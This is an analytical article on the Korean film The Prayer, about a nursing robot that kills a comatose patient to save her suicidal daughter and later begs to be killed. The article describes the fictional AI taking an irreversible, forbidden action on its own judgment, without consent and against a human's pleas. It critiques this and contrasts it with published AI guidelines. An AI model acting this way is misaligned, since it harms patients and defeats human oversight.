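# The Prayer (SF8, 2020), a Korean television film about a nursing robot that kills its patient

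## The film, its source story and its versions

*The Prayer* (간호중, romanised as *Ganhojung*) is a South Korean science-fiction film about a nursing robot that kills its patient. Min Kyu-dong directed it and co-wrote the script with Kim Ji-hee, based on a short story by Kim Hye-jin. It first appeared in July 2020 as the opening episode of *SF8*, an anthology of eight stories about the near future, and a longer cut reached Korean cinemas in December 2021. The robot cares for a woman who has been in a coma for ten years and for the woman's daughter, who is exhausted and close to suicide. The robot decides that the daughter can live only if the mother dies.

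### Setting, characters and plot

The story is set in Seoul in 2046, according to *The Prayer (2020)*, a review of the feature on the blog kaist455. Most of the action takes place in one building, the Paradise Nursing Hospital. The country's population has grown very old. In *The Birth of Korean-Style SF*, published in Asia Economy, the critic Kim Sun-young points to a scene in which the daughter finds that a nursing hospital has replaced her former high school. Families are still responsible for looking after their sick, but those who can afford it buy a robot to help.

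Each patient has a guardian, the family member responsible for them, and the manufacturer normally gives the robot that guardian's face. The Windows on Worlds review of the feature, *The Prayer (간호중, Min Kyu-dong, 2020)*, explains that the likeness is meant to comfort the patient. A guardian who spends her days at the bedside is therefore also with a robot that looks like her.

The robot's abilities depend on how much the guardian paid. Even the entry-level model is expensive, and Asian Movie Pulse adds that the robots need constant maintenance and that extra features cost more. The entry-level model performs basic nursing and leaves the rest to the family. The more expensive model has an additional language unit that lets it hold a real conversation, and it notices when the person talking to it is unwell.

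The plot depends on an easily missed rule about care targets, the people a robot has a registered duty to look after. Usually the patient is the only one, but a guardian can accept an offer to be listed as a second, and the daughter in the film has done so. Her robot is therefore doing its job when it starts to worry about her. The basic model next door has no such duty to its guardian.

The daughter is Yeon Jung-in (Lee Yoo-young). Her mother (Moon Sook) has been unconscious since a stroke, and Jung-in has nobody to share the nursing with. She also runs a small, nearly bankrupt printing company because her father wanted her to keep it going after his death. At a job interview elsewhere, she is told that at her age she should at least have a husband.

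Jung-in buys the advanced robot and names her Gan Ho-joong, a pun on the Korean title, which means "nursing in progress". Lee also plays Ho-joong, in a nurse's uniform and a bob. Dramabeans, in its review *SF8* (2020), argues that Ho-joong is the real lead. That seems right, since the camera stays with her when Jung-in disappears for a week.

In the next room Choi Jung-gil (Yeom Hye-ran) nurses her husband, who seems to have advanced dementia and is sometimes violent. She could only afford a basic robot, so she does much of the work herself. The fourth main character, Sister Sabina (Ye Soo-jung), is an elderly Catholic nun who visits the hospital to support the guardians. She leaves a card for a telephone line, not expecting a robot to call it. PopGeeks' *SF8-The Prayer* reports that the card reads "The Call to Save Lives".

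The Review Geek's *Pray With Me, Sister* has the fullest outline of what follows. Jung-gil tries to smother her husband, but her robot stops her. She then takes an overdose and begs the robot for help, but it lets her die because only her husband is its care target. Shaken, Jung-in tells Ho-joong that she is going to die too. Ho-joong telephones Sabina and asks what to do if a patient must die to save her family. A week later Ho-joong finally reaches Jung-in, finds her in despair and decides to kill the mother. Sabina pleads with her over the telephone, but Ho-joong goes ahead. Jung-in is trying to hang herself when news of the death interrupts her. At the hospital Ho-joong embraces her and tries to kiss her, but Jung-in then sees the robot's footage of the killing and beats her until she stops working. A year later, Sabina learns from Jung-in that Ho-joong went back to her German manufacturer,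 and finds her in cold storage. Ho-joong is in pain and asks Sabina to kill her. Sabina, a nun, refuses because she believes it is a sin, and Ho-joong calls her a hypocrite. The two are praying together when the manufacturer's people come in.

### Kim Hye-jin's story

The source story is "TRS가 돌보고 있습니다", roughly "TRS Is Taking Care", which Hubble published in 2018 in its collection of winners of the second Korean Science Literature Award. AsianWiki's *SF8* dates the book to 7 March 2018 and gives its title as *Gwannaebunsil*. TRS is the name of the care robot, and some festival notes and reviews of the film also call Ho-joong "the TRS", which can confuse anyone who has only seen the episode.

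The literary scholar An Seo-hyun (2022), in *여성 SF가 사유하는 돌봄의 익숙한 미래* (an article on how Korean women's science fiction imagines the future of care), summarises the story's central problem. The robot looks after an old person who has been unconscious for ten years, sees that the patient's son and guardian is wearing out, and can find no way to save them both. Min kept this situation, including the ten years, but changed the son to a daughter.

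Making the guardian a daughter rather than a son lets one actress play both guardian and robot, so that Jung-in's conversations with Ho-joong look like conversations with herself. It also focuses the film more sharply on women. Kim Sun-young observes that every care robot on screen is female in form, and takes this as a grim forecast that nursing will still be women's work. She reads the insult at the job interview the same way.

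The neighbour is also in the story, which portrays her differently. In a long passage that An Seo-hyun quotes, she is an old woman who has nursed her husband for years. She has gone into debt to bring in a robot, with a government subsidy, because it costs a little less than a human carer. The robot stops her husband from leaving the hospital and standing in the middle of the road, as he used to. But the hospital bills and the charges for the robot keep growing, and she expects to have to return it and take her husband out of the hospital. She limps and cannot pay for the knee operation that her doctors recommend. She also feels guilty, as though she had locked her husband in a prison and hired the robot as his guard.

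An Seo-hyun treats Kim's old woman as a case of caregiver suicide, so she and Jung-gil come to the same end, though what wears them down differs somewhat. The old woman's robot does what she got it for, but the expense and the guilt still crush her. Jung-gil is poor as well, but Min shows her poverty through her robot. She has bought the cheap model, which does little for her, while Jung-in has a far better one on the other side of the wall. The film needs that contrast because it compares two robots with different duties.

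It is harder to say how much of the second half comes from Kim. An Seo-hyun discusses the story up to the point where TRS has to face the limits of its own existence, but mentions neither a nun nor an ending, so it is unclear from her article whether Sabina or the robot's plea for death came from Kim's story or from Min and Kim Ji-hee's script. An focuses on the argument that a machine can take over the physical labour of care, but someone still has to give the patient time and attention, and that person needs care in turn. Lee Haeng-mi is blunter in *The Aporia of Artificial Intelligence and Empathy in Korean Science Fiction* (2025), finding in the same story an "ethical vacuum" that opens when people delegate care to technology.

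### Eight directors and a small budget

*SF8* was an attempt to get Korean film directors to make science fiction for television. The streaming service Wavve invested in the series, the broadcaster MBC planned it with the Directors Guild of Korea, and Soo Film produced it, according to Kim Heung-soon's *Wavve Releases Entire Original Drama 'SF8' Today*. The guild exists to protect the freedom and rights of filmmakers. It had 361 members at the time, including Bong Joon-ho and Park Chan-wook, according to HanCinema's *MBC to Present Sci-Fi Anthology With Film Directors* (2020). Eight members made one episode each. Besides *The Prayer*, the episodes include one about a fortune-telling AI that people treat as a god and another about a detective with an artificial partner in her brain.

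Every episode had the same budget, and the whole series cost less than a small commercial film. The crews had at most ten filming sessions per episode, and all eight shoots took place between 21 February and 7 May 2020. These limits presumably help explain why *The Prayer* has a small cast and is set in a handful of rooms and corridors. Roh Deok, who directed the second episode, said that she and her colleagues had more independence than directors have on commercial productions.

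Min created the series, directed its first episode and led the year-long casting. He was also president of the guild. In a statement in the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's *MBC Presents (8 x 50’) a Korean Original Sci-Fi Anthology Series*, he said that many Korean directors had dreamed of making science fiction, but that high budgets and a narrow market had kept most of their ideas off the screen. He had looked for short projects that would give directors more room to work. He also wanted to carry over "the energy of recent science fiction novels". In line with that aim, *The Prayer* adapts a story that was barely two years old, and MHz Choice's *SF8*, an American streaming page, credits a Korean short story for the episode "Blink" too.

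*SF8* also carried some national feeling. At the launch, Min said people think of science fiction as "large, difficult, and monopolized by the West". The press immediately compared the series to a Western one, as in The Korea Times' *'SF8' is Korean equivalent of Netflix Original 'Black Mirror'* (2020). Min replied that *SF8* had more variety because eight different filmmakers had made it.

### The television version and the feature

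In April 2020, MBC was to show two 40-minute episodes a week for four weeks, according to HanCinema's *From Moon So-ri to Ahn Hee-yeon, Drama and Movie Blending Project "SF8"*. By the press conference in July, the episodes had grown to about 50 minutes each, according to The Jakarta Post's *Korean film directors venture for sci-fi anthology with SF8* (2020).

Wavve released directors' cuts of all eight episodes on 10 July 2020. MBC then broadcast one episode a week, starting with *The Prayer* on Friday 14 August. Kim Sun-young's article gives 17 August as the date, which was still the plan when she wrote it in July. MyDramaList's *SF8* page lists the television version at 53 minutes.

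Festivals showed the film both as an episode and as a longer feature. The Bucheon International Fantastic Film Festival, in Korea, gave the whole series a special showing in 2020, which Kim Heung-soon had announced in *Wave Original 'SF8' Officially Invited to Bucheon Film Festival*. That September the New York Asian Film Festival put the episode online for American viewers as an international premiere. The festival's *SF8* (2020) gives its running time as 52 minutes. On 13 August 2021 the same festival held a second international premiere, this time of the feature version, which the festival's *The Prayer* (2021) lists at 79 minutes. A London screening followed on 22 October.

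The feature opened in Korean cinemas on 2 December 2021, according to both HanCinema's advance notice, *Trailer Released for the Upcoming Korean Movie "The Prayer"*, and the box-office record in The Numbers' *Ganhojung (2021 South Korea)*. RMDB's *The Prayer* lists 25 November instead, but it is a general film listing with no box-office record behind it. The Numbers puts the takings at $17,624, so very few people can have seen the film in a cinema, though the shorter version had already been shown on Korean television.

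The feature is about 26 minutes longer than the episode, and it is not clear what was added. The story and the last encounter between Ho-joong and Sabina are the same. Windows on Worlds, writing about the feature, describes some material on Jung-gil that Dramabeans and The Review Geek do not mention in their accounts of the episode. She complains to the manufacturer about her robot, and the company bluntly tells her that she does not know how to work it and should ask her children to teach her. She seems to have had one child, who is no longer in touch with her. These scenes may be new, but they may equally have been in the episode, since a plot summary could easily omit a call to customer service.

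## Two robots and the people they are told to protect

### Jung-gil and the basic robot

Jung-gil's robot saves her husband from her and then lets her die. According to Dramabeans, the robot does both because it must protect its patient at all costs, and Jung-gil is not its patient.

The robot makes no mistake in following its instructions. It has one care target, and he is still alive when his wife, Jung-gil, dies. She dies in a hospital in front of the robot, which could presumably have called somebody but had no instruction to do so. The robot is not a very good nurse, and Asian Movie Pulse notes that it cannot keep its patient from injuring himself, but bad nursing is not the cause of Jung-gil's death.

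Saving Jung-gil would not have harmed her husband, and he arguably needed her alive, since she did his laundry, cleaned up after his rages and paid for his care. According to Dramabeans, he has a period of lucidity while she is dying, so he may have understood what was happening. A robot with a slightly broader idea of his welfare would have saved her for his sake.

There is still a good case for a robot that protects only the patient. The husband is confused and dependent, and the person most likely to kill him is his exhausted wife, Jung-gil, who is alone with him every day. If the robot had also weighed her misery, it might have hesitated when she tried to smother him. Jung-in's mother would have been safer with Jung-gil's robot than with her own.

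The designers mistakenly treated the rule that the robot must protect its patient first as permission to ignore other people. They could have told it to put the patient first and to help anyone else when that does the patient no harm. Instead, they seem to have sold concern for the guardian as part of the better model.

Dramabeans points out that the film opens with Sister Sabina reading the story of Cain and Abel, in which Cain, asked about the brother he has murdered, replies, "Am I my brother's keeper?" Ho-joong is the keeper of two people, one of whom she kills, while Jung-gil's robot is the keeper of only one.

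### How Ho-joong reaches her decision

Ho-joong has nursed the mother day and night for most of her ten years in a coma. The daughter, Jung-in, is Ho-joong's second care target, so Ho-joong watches her too. According to Dramabeans, she repeatedly checks Jung-in's mental health and calculates how much danger Jung-in is in. She also seems fond of her. The Review Geek describes an early scene in which Jung-in cuts her finger and Ho-joong tries to disinfect the wound with her mouth.

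Jung-gil's death affects the calculation in two ways. It pushes Jung-in, who was already struggling, into telling Ho-joong that she is going to die. It also leads Ho-joong to use what happened to Jung-gil as her measure of how much pain a guardian is in. That is understandable, since Ho-joong has just seen where exhaustion led the woman next door, but it is one case, and Jung-gil was older, had no one to look after her and had a robot that ignored her.

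Ho-joong first offers to book Jung-in an appointment with a psychiatrist. Jung-in smiles sadly and walks away. Ho-joong then has something like a breakdown. She plays back old memories, screams without making a sound, and freezes. Sabina passes by and assumes Ho-joong is recharging.

When Ho-joong wakes, Jung-in is gone, and she does not come back for a week. *The Prayer (2020)* describes the robot's reasoning that Jung-in will very probably take her own life, and that preventing this requires freeing her from her mother. Dramabeans quotes the harsher version, "One person must die to save the other." At first Ho-joong cannot decide whose life matters more.

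Ho-joong wants to be sure that her decision is right, so she telephones Sabina, a nun with nothing to gain from the answer. A viewer on MyDramaList remembers a call in which Sabina explains prayer, love and feelings to her, but the explanations do not change Ho-joong's mind. When Ho-joong at last gets through to Jung-in, Jung-in is throwing glasses and tells her to shut up, which convinces Ho-joong that her decision is right. She defends it to Sabina on the telephone by playing recordings from the past. Sabina pleads with her not to kill a human being. Ho-joong asks Sabina to pray with her for Jung-in, and kills Jung-in's mother.

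The news arrives in time to stop Jung-in's suicide attempt. At the hospital, the robot Ho-joong tries to kiss her, apparently having mistaken grief for something else. Jung-in then learns from someone in charge that the death was not natural. When she asks Ho-joong for the recording, it shows her, which leads to the beating. One Dramabeans commenter was shocked by a gossiping crowd who wished their own robots would do the same.

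### Does the argument work?

Ho-joong's reasoning needs three premises:

1. Jung-in will very probably kill herself if nothing changes.
2. Only her mother's death can prevent it.
3. Her life matters more than her mother's.

The first premise turns out to be right, because Jung-in tried to kill herself before she knew that her mother was dead. Anyone who thinks Ho-joong should have waited has to accept that Jung-in would probably have died. Ho-joong could not know that in advance, but her estimate was good, even though part of it came from a single neighbour.

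The second premise is much weaker. *The Prayer (2020)* credits Ho-joong with seeing that Jung-in must be free of her mother. But Jung-in could have been freed from the nursing, and perhaps from the bills, while her mother was still alive. Ho-joong could have told the hospital that a guardian was missing and in danger. She could have taken over at the bedside and told Jung-in to stay away for a month. When she spoke by telephone to Sabina, who runs a line for desperate guardians, she seems to have spent the conversation on whether to kill the mother. She could have asked Sabina to go and find Jung-in.

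She could also have talked to Jung-in about the mother's treatment. Windows on Worlds describes Jung-in worrying whether her mother would want her life prolonged like this, so the subject was already open between them. None of these alternatives was certain to work, and none would have saved the printing company, but one refused appointment is poor evidence that they would all have failed.

The third premise, "One person must die to save the other," describes an even exchange at best, which gives no reason to kill if the two lives count equally. Let p be the chance that Jung-in dies if her mother lives, and q the chance that she dies even if Ho-joong kills her mother. Waiting leads to p expected deaths. Killing leads to 1 + q, because the mother dies for certain and Jung-in may die as well. Since p cannot be more than 1, killing never reduces the expected number of deaths, however accurate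 the forecast.

Ho-joong therefore has to count the mother's life as some fraction, w, of the daughter's. Killing the mother is better only if w is less than p − q. With invented figures of 90% for p and 30% for q, her life must count for less than 60% of Jung-in's. Many people would accept that about a woman who has been unconscious for ten years and has almost no chance of waking, but it is a judgment about what such a life is worth, and Ho-joong cannot reach it by monitoring Jung-in. According to Dramabeans, this is also where Ho-joong hesitates.

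Ho-joong could have made a better argument, though none of these reviews attributes it to her. If Jung-in dies, perhaps nobody will pay for the hospital or the robot, and her mother may die soon afterwards. If the mother's death were certain in that case, waiting would lose an expected 2p lives, or 1.8 on the same invented figures, while killing her would still lose 1.3. In this version, the mother's life can count as much as her daughter's, because the mother is likely to die either way. The argument depends on a guess about what the hospital would do with a patient who had no family left.

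Both versions also depend on q, and Ho-joong's worst mistake seems to be about q. Windows on Worlds argues that she doesn't understand what the killing will do to Jung-in, who would obviously feel responsible if the robot she had hired killed her mother. Ho-joong treats the mother as a burden on Jung-in and overlooks Jung-in's love for her. If guilt makes Jung-in as likely to kill herself as exhaustion did, then q is as high as p and killing the mother has not reduced the risk. The attempted kiss suggests that Ho-joong had not considered this possibility at all.

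The mother could not consent to being killed, and Ho-joong did not ask Jung-in. By registering as a care target, Jung-in had agreed to let the robot look after her, but not to her mother's death. Judging by her reaction to the recording, she would almost certainly have refused. Ho-joong was also a poor judge of whose life mattered more, because she had fallen in love with Jung-in.

The Review Geek thinks that Ho-joong in a way rescued Jung-in, because the call about the death interrupted Jung-in's suicide attempt. Ho-joong certainly caused the call, but nothing in the reviews suggests that she knew what Jung-in was doing at that moment, and any other call might have interrupted the attempt too. If the hospital had rung a little later, Jung-in would have died as well as her mother. A year on, Jung-in does seem much better, although she still resents the robot. This supports Ho-joong's belief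 that Jung-in could recover once her mother was gone, but only weakly, because people also come through suicidal crises without anyone else dying.

### Sabina's rule

Sabina answers that Ho-joong must not kill a human being. For her this is a religious rule, but one can defend it without religion. Ho-joong is acting alone on a forecast that nobody else has checked, the patient cannot object, and Ho-joong is attached to the person who is supposed to benefit. An agent in that position is quite likely to be wrong and to have trouble noticing it, and if she is wrong about the mother, she cannot undo the killing. A flat prohibition will sometimes give the wrong answer, but it may do so less often than Ho-joong's calculations would.

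The rule also protects people other than the mother. A patient who cannot move or speak has to be able to rely on her nurse, and she can't if the nurse is keeping track of how much trouble she causes her family. The hospital is full of worn-out guardians, and if Ho-joong's reasoning is sound for Jung-in, it is presumably sound for many of them. Any patient whose guardian had also registered as a care target would then be at risk whenever that guardian became desperate enough.

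Ho-joong has a strong counterargument because the rule does nothing to protect Jung-in. Jung-gil's robot killed nobody, and Jung-gil died in front of it. If Ho-joong had obeyed Sabina and done nothing else, Jung-in would probably have died too, and Sabina's conscience would have been clear. Sabina is also open to some criticism. She learns from the first call that a robot is thinking of killing a patient to save a guardian's life, yet neither Dramabeans nor The Review Geek mentions her trying to find Jung-in or warn the hospital.

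So the rule must be paired with a duty to help by every means short of killing. With that duty added, Sabina seems to have the stronger argument, mainly because Ho-joong had so many things left to try. If Ho-joong had tried them all and could be nearly certain of the outcome, her case would be much harder to answer, but Min does not put her in that position.

### Disobedient or too literal?

Nobody tells Ho-joong to kill the mother. The Review Geek says the killing goes against her core programming, and *The Prayer (2020)* calls the mother her first priority. If her instructions rank the two women that way, she plainly disobeys them by sacrificing the one she should have put first.

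Asian Movie Pulse finds the instructions less clear. It says that helping Jung-in is, strictly speaking, outside the robot's core values but within the guidelines of her programming. The remark is about helping the daughter, not killing the mother, but it allows another reading. Ho-joong has to look after two people, concludes that she can't keep both alive, and saves the one who still has a life ahead of her. On this reading she is as literal as the robot next door, because both machines carry out the words of their duty in a way that the people who paid for them would never have wanted.

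The literal reading only works, though, if "look after Jung-in" means "keep Jung-in alive by any means". It also has to allow Ho-joong to sacrifice the mother, whom she was told to nurse. It is probably fairest to say that Ho-joong breaks one instruction by taking another much too far. She doesn't seem to be rebelling against people in general, since she consults Sabina beforehand and shows Jung-in the recording afterwards.

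Real AI companies also write instructions for such conflicts. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A "chain of command" ranks conflicting instructions largely by who gave them, which would not settle a conflict between two duties from the same source. An earlier version of the document, OpenAI (2025), told the model to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles clashed. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the new text requires a model to get explicit and specific permission before it causes side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The model must also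 accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident, must not hide relevant information from the people overseeing it, and should raise concerns through proper channels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a further passage, under which a model may help someone reflect but may not treat its prediction of her eventual choice as a choice she has made. The Spec would allow Ho-joong's risk estimate and her offer of a psychiatrist, and probably her asking Sabina for advice. It would rule out deciding on Jung-in's behalf, going ahead without telling the hospital, and the killing itself.

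In the film, the German manufacturer examines Ho-joong and locates the fault in her language unit. Windows on Worlds takes this to mean that she understands people too well, and suggests that she misunderstands them instead, especially when it comes to guilt and love. The makers do have a point, since without the unit Ho-joong might never have grasped how desperate Jung-in was. But Ho-joong also differs from the robot next door in having a second care target. If she had only the mother to look after, she would have had far less reason to kill her, however well she could talk. If the company removed only the language unit, it would still be selling a robot with two people to protect and no instruction about what to do when it thinks it can save only one.

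## The robot asks to die

### The last act

A year after the killing, Sabina hears from Jung-in that Ho-joong went back to Germany for inspection, and travels to the manufacturer's headquarters to find her.

Ho-joong had stopped working when Jung-in beat her, so somebody at the company must have repaired her or at least switched her back on. The engineers want to know why she malfunctioned. Windows on Worlds reports that in the feature version, she lies on a table and describes their study of her as something close to torture. "What do I go through this pain for!" she cries. She also tells Sabina that she has been praying every day.

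Ho-joong asks Sabina to kill her. Sabina refuses because it would be a sin. Red light fills the room as Ho-joong wails and calls Sabina a hypocrite, accusing her of letting Ho-joong suffer to keep her own conscience clean. Sabina kneels beside her and they pray together. The manufacturer's people walk into the warehouse, and the film ends.

By this point the film has included a lot of prayer, and some speech that only sounds like prayer. The Review Geek describes an opening prayer that turns into a racket of voices around a man's bed. After Jung-in destroys the robot, two caregivers mutter instructions in unison, as if praying. On the night of the killing, Ho-joong wanted Sabina to pray with her while Sabina was begging for the mother's life. Sabina joins the last prayer willingly, though when they first talked she had dismissed the idea that something made by people might want access to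 God.

Min does not show what happens next. The company might keep studying Ho-joong, repair her, or scrap her. If it scraps her, she gets what she asked for and Sabina's conscience stays clean, which would support Ho-joong's point. It is also unclear whether the prayer has helped. Windows on Worlds finds some release from pain in the prayer, but the people who were hurting Ho-joong still have her.

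One viewer on MyDramaList remembers Ho-joong going mad and starting to control other systems, but does not know what this means. If the viewer is right, the company has a better reason to keep Ho-joong locked up than the other accounts suggest. The New York Asian Film Festival's notes also mention horrific consequences "for the very future of robot technology", though festival notes tend to be promotional.

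### Who wants to die?

Euthanasia usually means ending a person's life for their own good, most often to stop their suffering. It is voluntary if the person can decide and asks for it. It is non-voluntary if the person cannot say whether they want it, as with a newborn or someone in a coma. It is involuntary if the person could have answered but said no or was never asked, and most people would call that murder even if the motive was kind.

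Jung-gil's attempt to smother her husband is hard to classify because it is unclear whether she did it for his sake or her own. His dementia is bad enough that she may well have thought he would be better off dead. If so, this was attempted non-voluntary euthanasia. But he still has lucid periods, including one while she is dying, so she could perhaps have waited for one and asked him. Dramabeans describes the attempt as a desperate act by a woman who could see no end to her own struggles. If that is right, his good was at most part of her reason.

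Ho-joong decides to kill the mother because of the daughter's state, not the mother's. This motive complicates what otherwise looks like a textbook case of non-voluntary euthanasia, in which a nurse ends the life of a patient who will almost certainly never wake. If the daughter, Jung-in, had been coping well, with a healthy business and a sister to share the visits, Ho-joong would have gone on nursing the mother, as she had for years, even though the mother's condition would have been exactly the same. And if the mother had been in slightly better condition but Jung-in just as desperate, Ho-joong's argument would still have applied.

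The review *The Prayer (2020)* describes Ho-joong deciding that she must do something for both women, which is slight evidence that she thought death would be good for the mother as well. Ho-joong could have argued for euthanasia from Jung-in's doubts about prolonging her mother's life. But she tells Sabina that one person must die to save another. Calling that euthanasia makes it sound kinder to the mother than it was, because she was killed for someone else's benefit.

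Ho-joong is the only character who explicitly asks anyone to kill her. Jung-in tells the robot that she is going to die but does not ask for help. Jung-gil begs a robot to save her after taking the pills. Windows on Worlds reads the film as an argument for euthanasia. If that is right, the argument must rest mainly on Ho-joong, because no human patient in the film asks to die.

If Ho-joong can suffer and make decisions, she is requesting voluntary euthanasia. Unlike in the mother's case, the one who would die is the one asking, and for her own sake. Her request would still fail the tests that most supporters of euthanasia want to apply. Dutch law, for example, requires a well-considered request, unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, and no reasonable alternative. Ho-joong's makers think her mind is faulty, which puts the first condition in doubt, though they would hardly be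 neutral assessors. The last condition is a bigger problem because her suffering, unlike that from an incurable disease, could be ended by telling the engineers to stop.

South Korean law, as it stood in late 2026, would allow none of these killings, and it probably would not have let doctors end the mother's treatment either. An act passed in 2016 and in force since 2018 lets them withhold or withdraw futile life-sustaining treatment, but *How national laws enhance palliative care integration* describes its procedures as focused on patients who are about to die. The act presumably does not cover a woman who has been stable in a coma for ten years until she is dying, even though one of the cases that led to it was a 2009 Supreme Court ruling that allowed the removal of a ventilator from a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Many such patients need only feeding and nursing, and the act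 does not let doctors stop food and water. If a dying patient's wishes are unknown, the whole family must agree, according to Jeong Ye-jin's *사전연명의료의향서 350만명 시대…임종 앞에선 여전히 어려운 선택* (2026). In November 2026, 84% of a citizens' panel supported allowing withdrawal earlier, from the terminal stage of an illness, though even that might not help someone whose coma is permanent but not fatal. The panel also backed letting a majority of the family decide, with 59% in favor. A government committee hopes to recommend reforms by the end of the year, according to La Vie Zine's *Korea to Draft Life-Sustaining Care Reform Plan by Year-End* (2026). Assisted dying remains illegal. The lawmaker Ahn Gyu-back introduced bills to permit it in 2022 and 2024. The first lapsed, and there is no sign that the second has passed.

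Under rules like today's, Ho-joong would have had no legal way to end the mother's life, and a frank talk with Jung-in about stopping her mother's treatment would probably have led nowhere. The rules may be different by 2046.

### Is Sabina a hypocrite?

Ho-joong's accusation implies a dilemma, though nobody in the film states it formally. If the commandment against killing doesn't protect a robot's life, ending that life isn't a sin, and Sabina has no reason to refuse. If it does, Ho-joong's pain matters as a person's would, and Sabina is choosing to let it continue.

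Sabina can't easily say that Ho-joong is just a machine, because she has called killing the robot a sin. According to The Review Geek, Sabina had pleaded on the telephone that Ho-joong should not kill a human being. That rule would not protect Ho-joong, who is not human, so Sabina must have widened it at some point, perhaps after a year of thinking about the call.

If the robot were a mere machine, her case for dying would be weak too. Something without life probably has no pain to end, in which case switching it off would be harmless but not an act of mercy.

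So Sabina has to accept that Ho-joong's life matters. She can then agree that the pain matters too and still deny that it justifies killing. Her church teaches roughly this about human beings. Catholics may take strong painkillers even if these could shorten their lives, and they may refuse burdensome treatment, but nobody may kill them to end their suffering, even if they ask. Many people find that answer cruel, but Sabina would presumably give it to a human patient in agony too, so she isn't treating Ho-joong any worse.

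It would have been stranger if Sabina had agreed. She had told Ho-joong not to kill one patient to end another's misery, and Ho-joong could fairly have asked why a nun was allowed to do what a robot was not. A good answer is that Ho-joong consents and the mother did not, but Sabina cannot use it because she believes a person's life is not theirs to give away.

The hardest possibility for Sabina is that Ho-joong is like an animal, somewhere between a lamp and a person. When a dog is in pain that nobody can treat, a vet puts it down, and few Catholics would call that a sin. The dog's pain matters, but its life isn't protected in the way a human life is. If the same is true of Ho-joong, Sabina should do as she asks, or at least find someone who will. To refuse, Sabina has to believe that Ho-joong is more than an animal. Ho-joong weakens her own case by praying, which animals don't do, because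 the more she seems to have a soul, the more reason Sabina has not to kill her.

Sabina may not know which of these Ho-joong is. Refusing is cautious in one way, since a death might be irreversible and she could change her mind later. But if Ho-joong can suffer, refusing also risks prolonging that suffering with each day Ho-joong stays on the table.

Sabina's position requires her to take the pain as seriously as the sin. If Ho-joong's life is sacred enough that ending it would be murder, then the engineers are torturing someone, and Sabina ought to be telling them to stop. She could demand that they disable whatever produces the pain, or ask them to switch Ho-joong off for a while. Ho-joong has already stopped and restarted once, so this need not be killing and would be closer to sedating a patient. Ho-joong might object that she would only wake up on the same table, but a temporary shutdown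 would still be better than nothing. Switching her off with no intention of restarting her would look a lot like what Sabina refuses to do.

Sabina has no chance to try any of this, because the company's people arrive only as the film ends. She has at least travelled to another continent to see a robot that everyone else has given up on, which is more than she seems to have done for Jung-in a year earlier. So the charge of hypocrisy fails as an objection to her refusal, though it would succeed if she said her prayer, felt better and went home.

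### Cain and Abel

The verses Sabina reads at the start come from Genesis 4. Cain, a farmer, kills his younger brother Abel, a shepherd, after God prefers Abel's offering to his. When God asks where Abel is, Cain lies that he doesn't know and asks whether he is his brother's keeper. Asia Economy quotes God's answer from the film: "Your brother's blood is crying out to me from the ground."

That line suits the mother, who has not been able to speak for ten years and cannot protest at her own death. Ho-joong is more honest than Cain, because she hands over the evidence when Jung-in asks for it, but her motive may be close to his. Cain was jealous, and Ho-joong, who loves Jung-in, kills the person who takes up most of Jung-in's life and then tries to kiss Jung-in. She could believe that she was saving Jung-in and still be jealous.

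Jung-in then beats Ho-joong, who has the same face as her, until the robot stops moving. This is the closest the film comes to showing one sibling kill another. Whether it counts as a killing depends on the question that divides Sabina and Ho-joong. If it does, Jung-in is also a Cain, although she had far more provocation.

Reviewers mention only the verses about the keeper and the blood, so Min may not have had the rest of the chapter in mind, but it fits his ending well. God sends Cain away to wander instead of putting him to death. Cain complains that the punishment is more than he can bear and that whoever finds him will kill him, so God puts a mark on him to prevent it. Ho-joong has also killed and also finds her punishment unbearable, but she begs for the death that Cain feared. Sabina would know that God protected the first murderer from being killed, and could reasonably think that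 she should do the same. Cain's punishment left him free to walk away, though, and a few verses later he has a son and is building a city.

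## How critics, scholars and viewers received it

Most reviewers of *The Prayer* wrote for small websites about film or Asian television, many of them during festivals. They generally liked it, with reservations, but disagreed about its subject.

### Euthanasia and the burden of care

The Windows on Worlds review says the film is about the right to die. It begins with Jung-in wondering whether the patients around her have anything to live for, and whether she is any different. By the last act, Sabina has become the robot's caregiver. The reviewer calls the film a powerful, if perhaps controversial, argument for letting people end their own suffering when they choose.

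The same reviewer complains that the film leans "uncomfortably into the burdens of care", which seems fair. A right to end one's own suffering belongs to the person who is suffering, but Min spends much of the film on what the patients' illnesses do to their families. A viewer could easily conclude that Jung-in's mother ought to die because she is ruining her daughter's life, whatever the mother herself would have wanted. Opponents of real assisted dying laws raise a similar concern that old and disabled people may ask to die mainly to stop being a burden.

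An Seo-hyun's article discusses both the film's source and a 2022 story by Gu Byeong-mo that makes the danger explicit. In Gu's story, half the population is over 61, and the national care insurance can no longer cover the cost of caring for so many old people. Care workers therefore demonstrate for legal euthanasia, at least for those who want it. The narrator, whose mother is in a care home, had expected the government to suggest it first.

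Other films offer clearer cases for a debate about euthanasia than *The Prayer*, in which the only character who asks to be killed is a robot. Choi Sung-min (2024), in *존엄한 죽음과 존엄한 삶의 조건들* (roughly "The Conditions of a Dignified Death and a Dignified Life"), discusses three, none of them Korean. *The Sea Inside* is about a paralysed man who wants to die, and *Everything Went Fine* is about a father who asks for help with his death. In *Plan 75*, which Choi treats as a warning, the Japanese state offers death to people over 75.

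### Women, age and money

Kim Sun-young, who reviewed the episode a month before its broadcast, was more interested in who does the nursing. She sees the demolished school, the female robots and the insulting job interview as parts of the future's "tilted playing field". She attributes Jung-in's melancholy to this setting, in which a young woman has to earn a living and nurse her mother with no help from anyone else. When Kim wrote, South Korea was not yet a super-aged society, usually defined as one in which at least a fifth of people are 65 or older. It became one in December 2024.

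In a footnote on robots that look after children, An cites the scholar Im So-yeon, who argues that designers make social robots female because people already think of care as women's work and find such robots easier to deal with. The film's robots look like women for a slightly different reason. The manufacturer copies the guardian's face, and the guardians are women. A son would presumably have got a male robot. This arguably makes Kim's point stronger, since daughters and wives would still be doing the nursing even if the company changed its designs.

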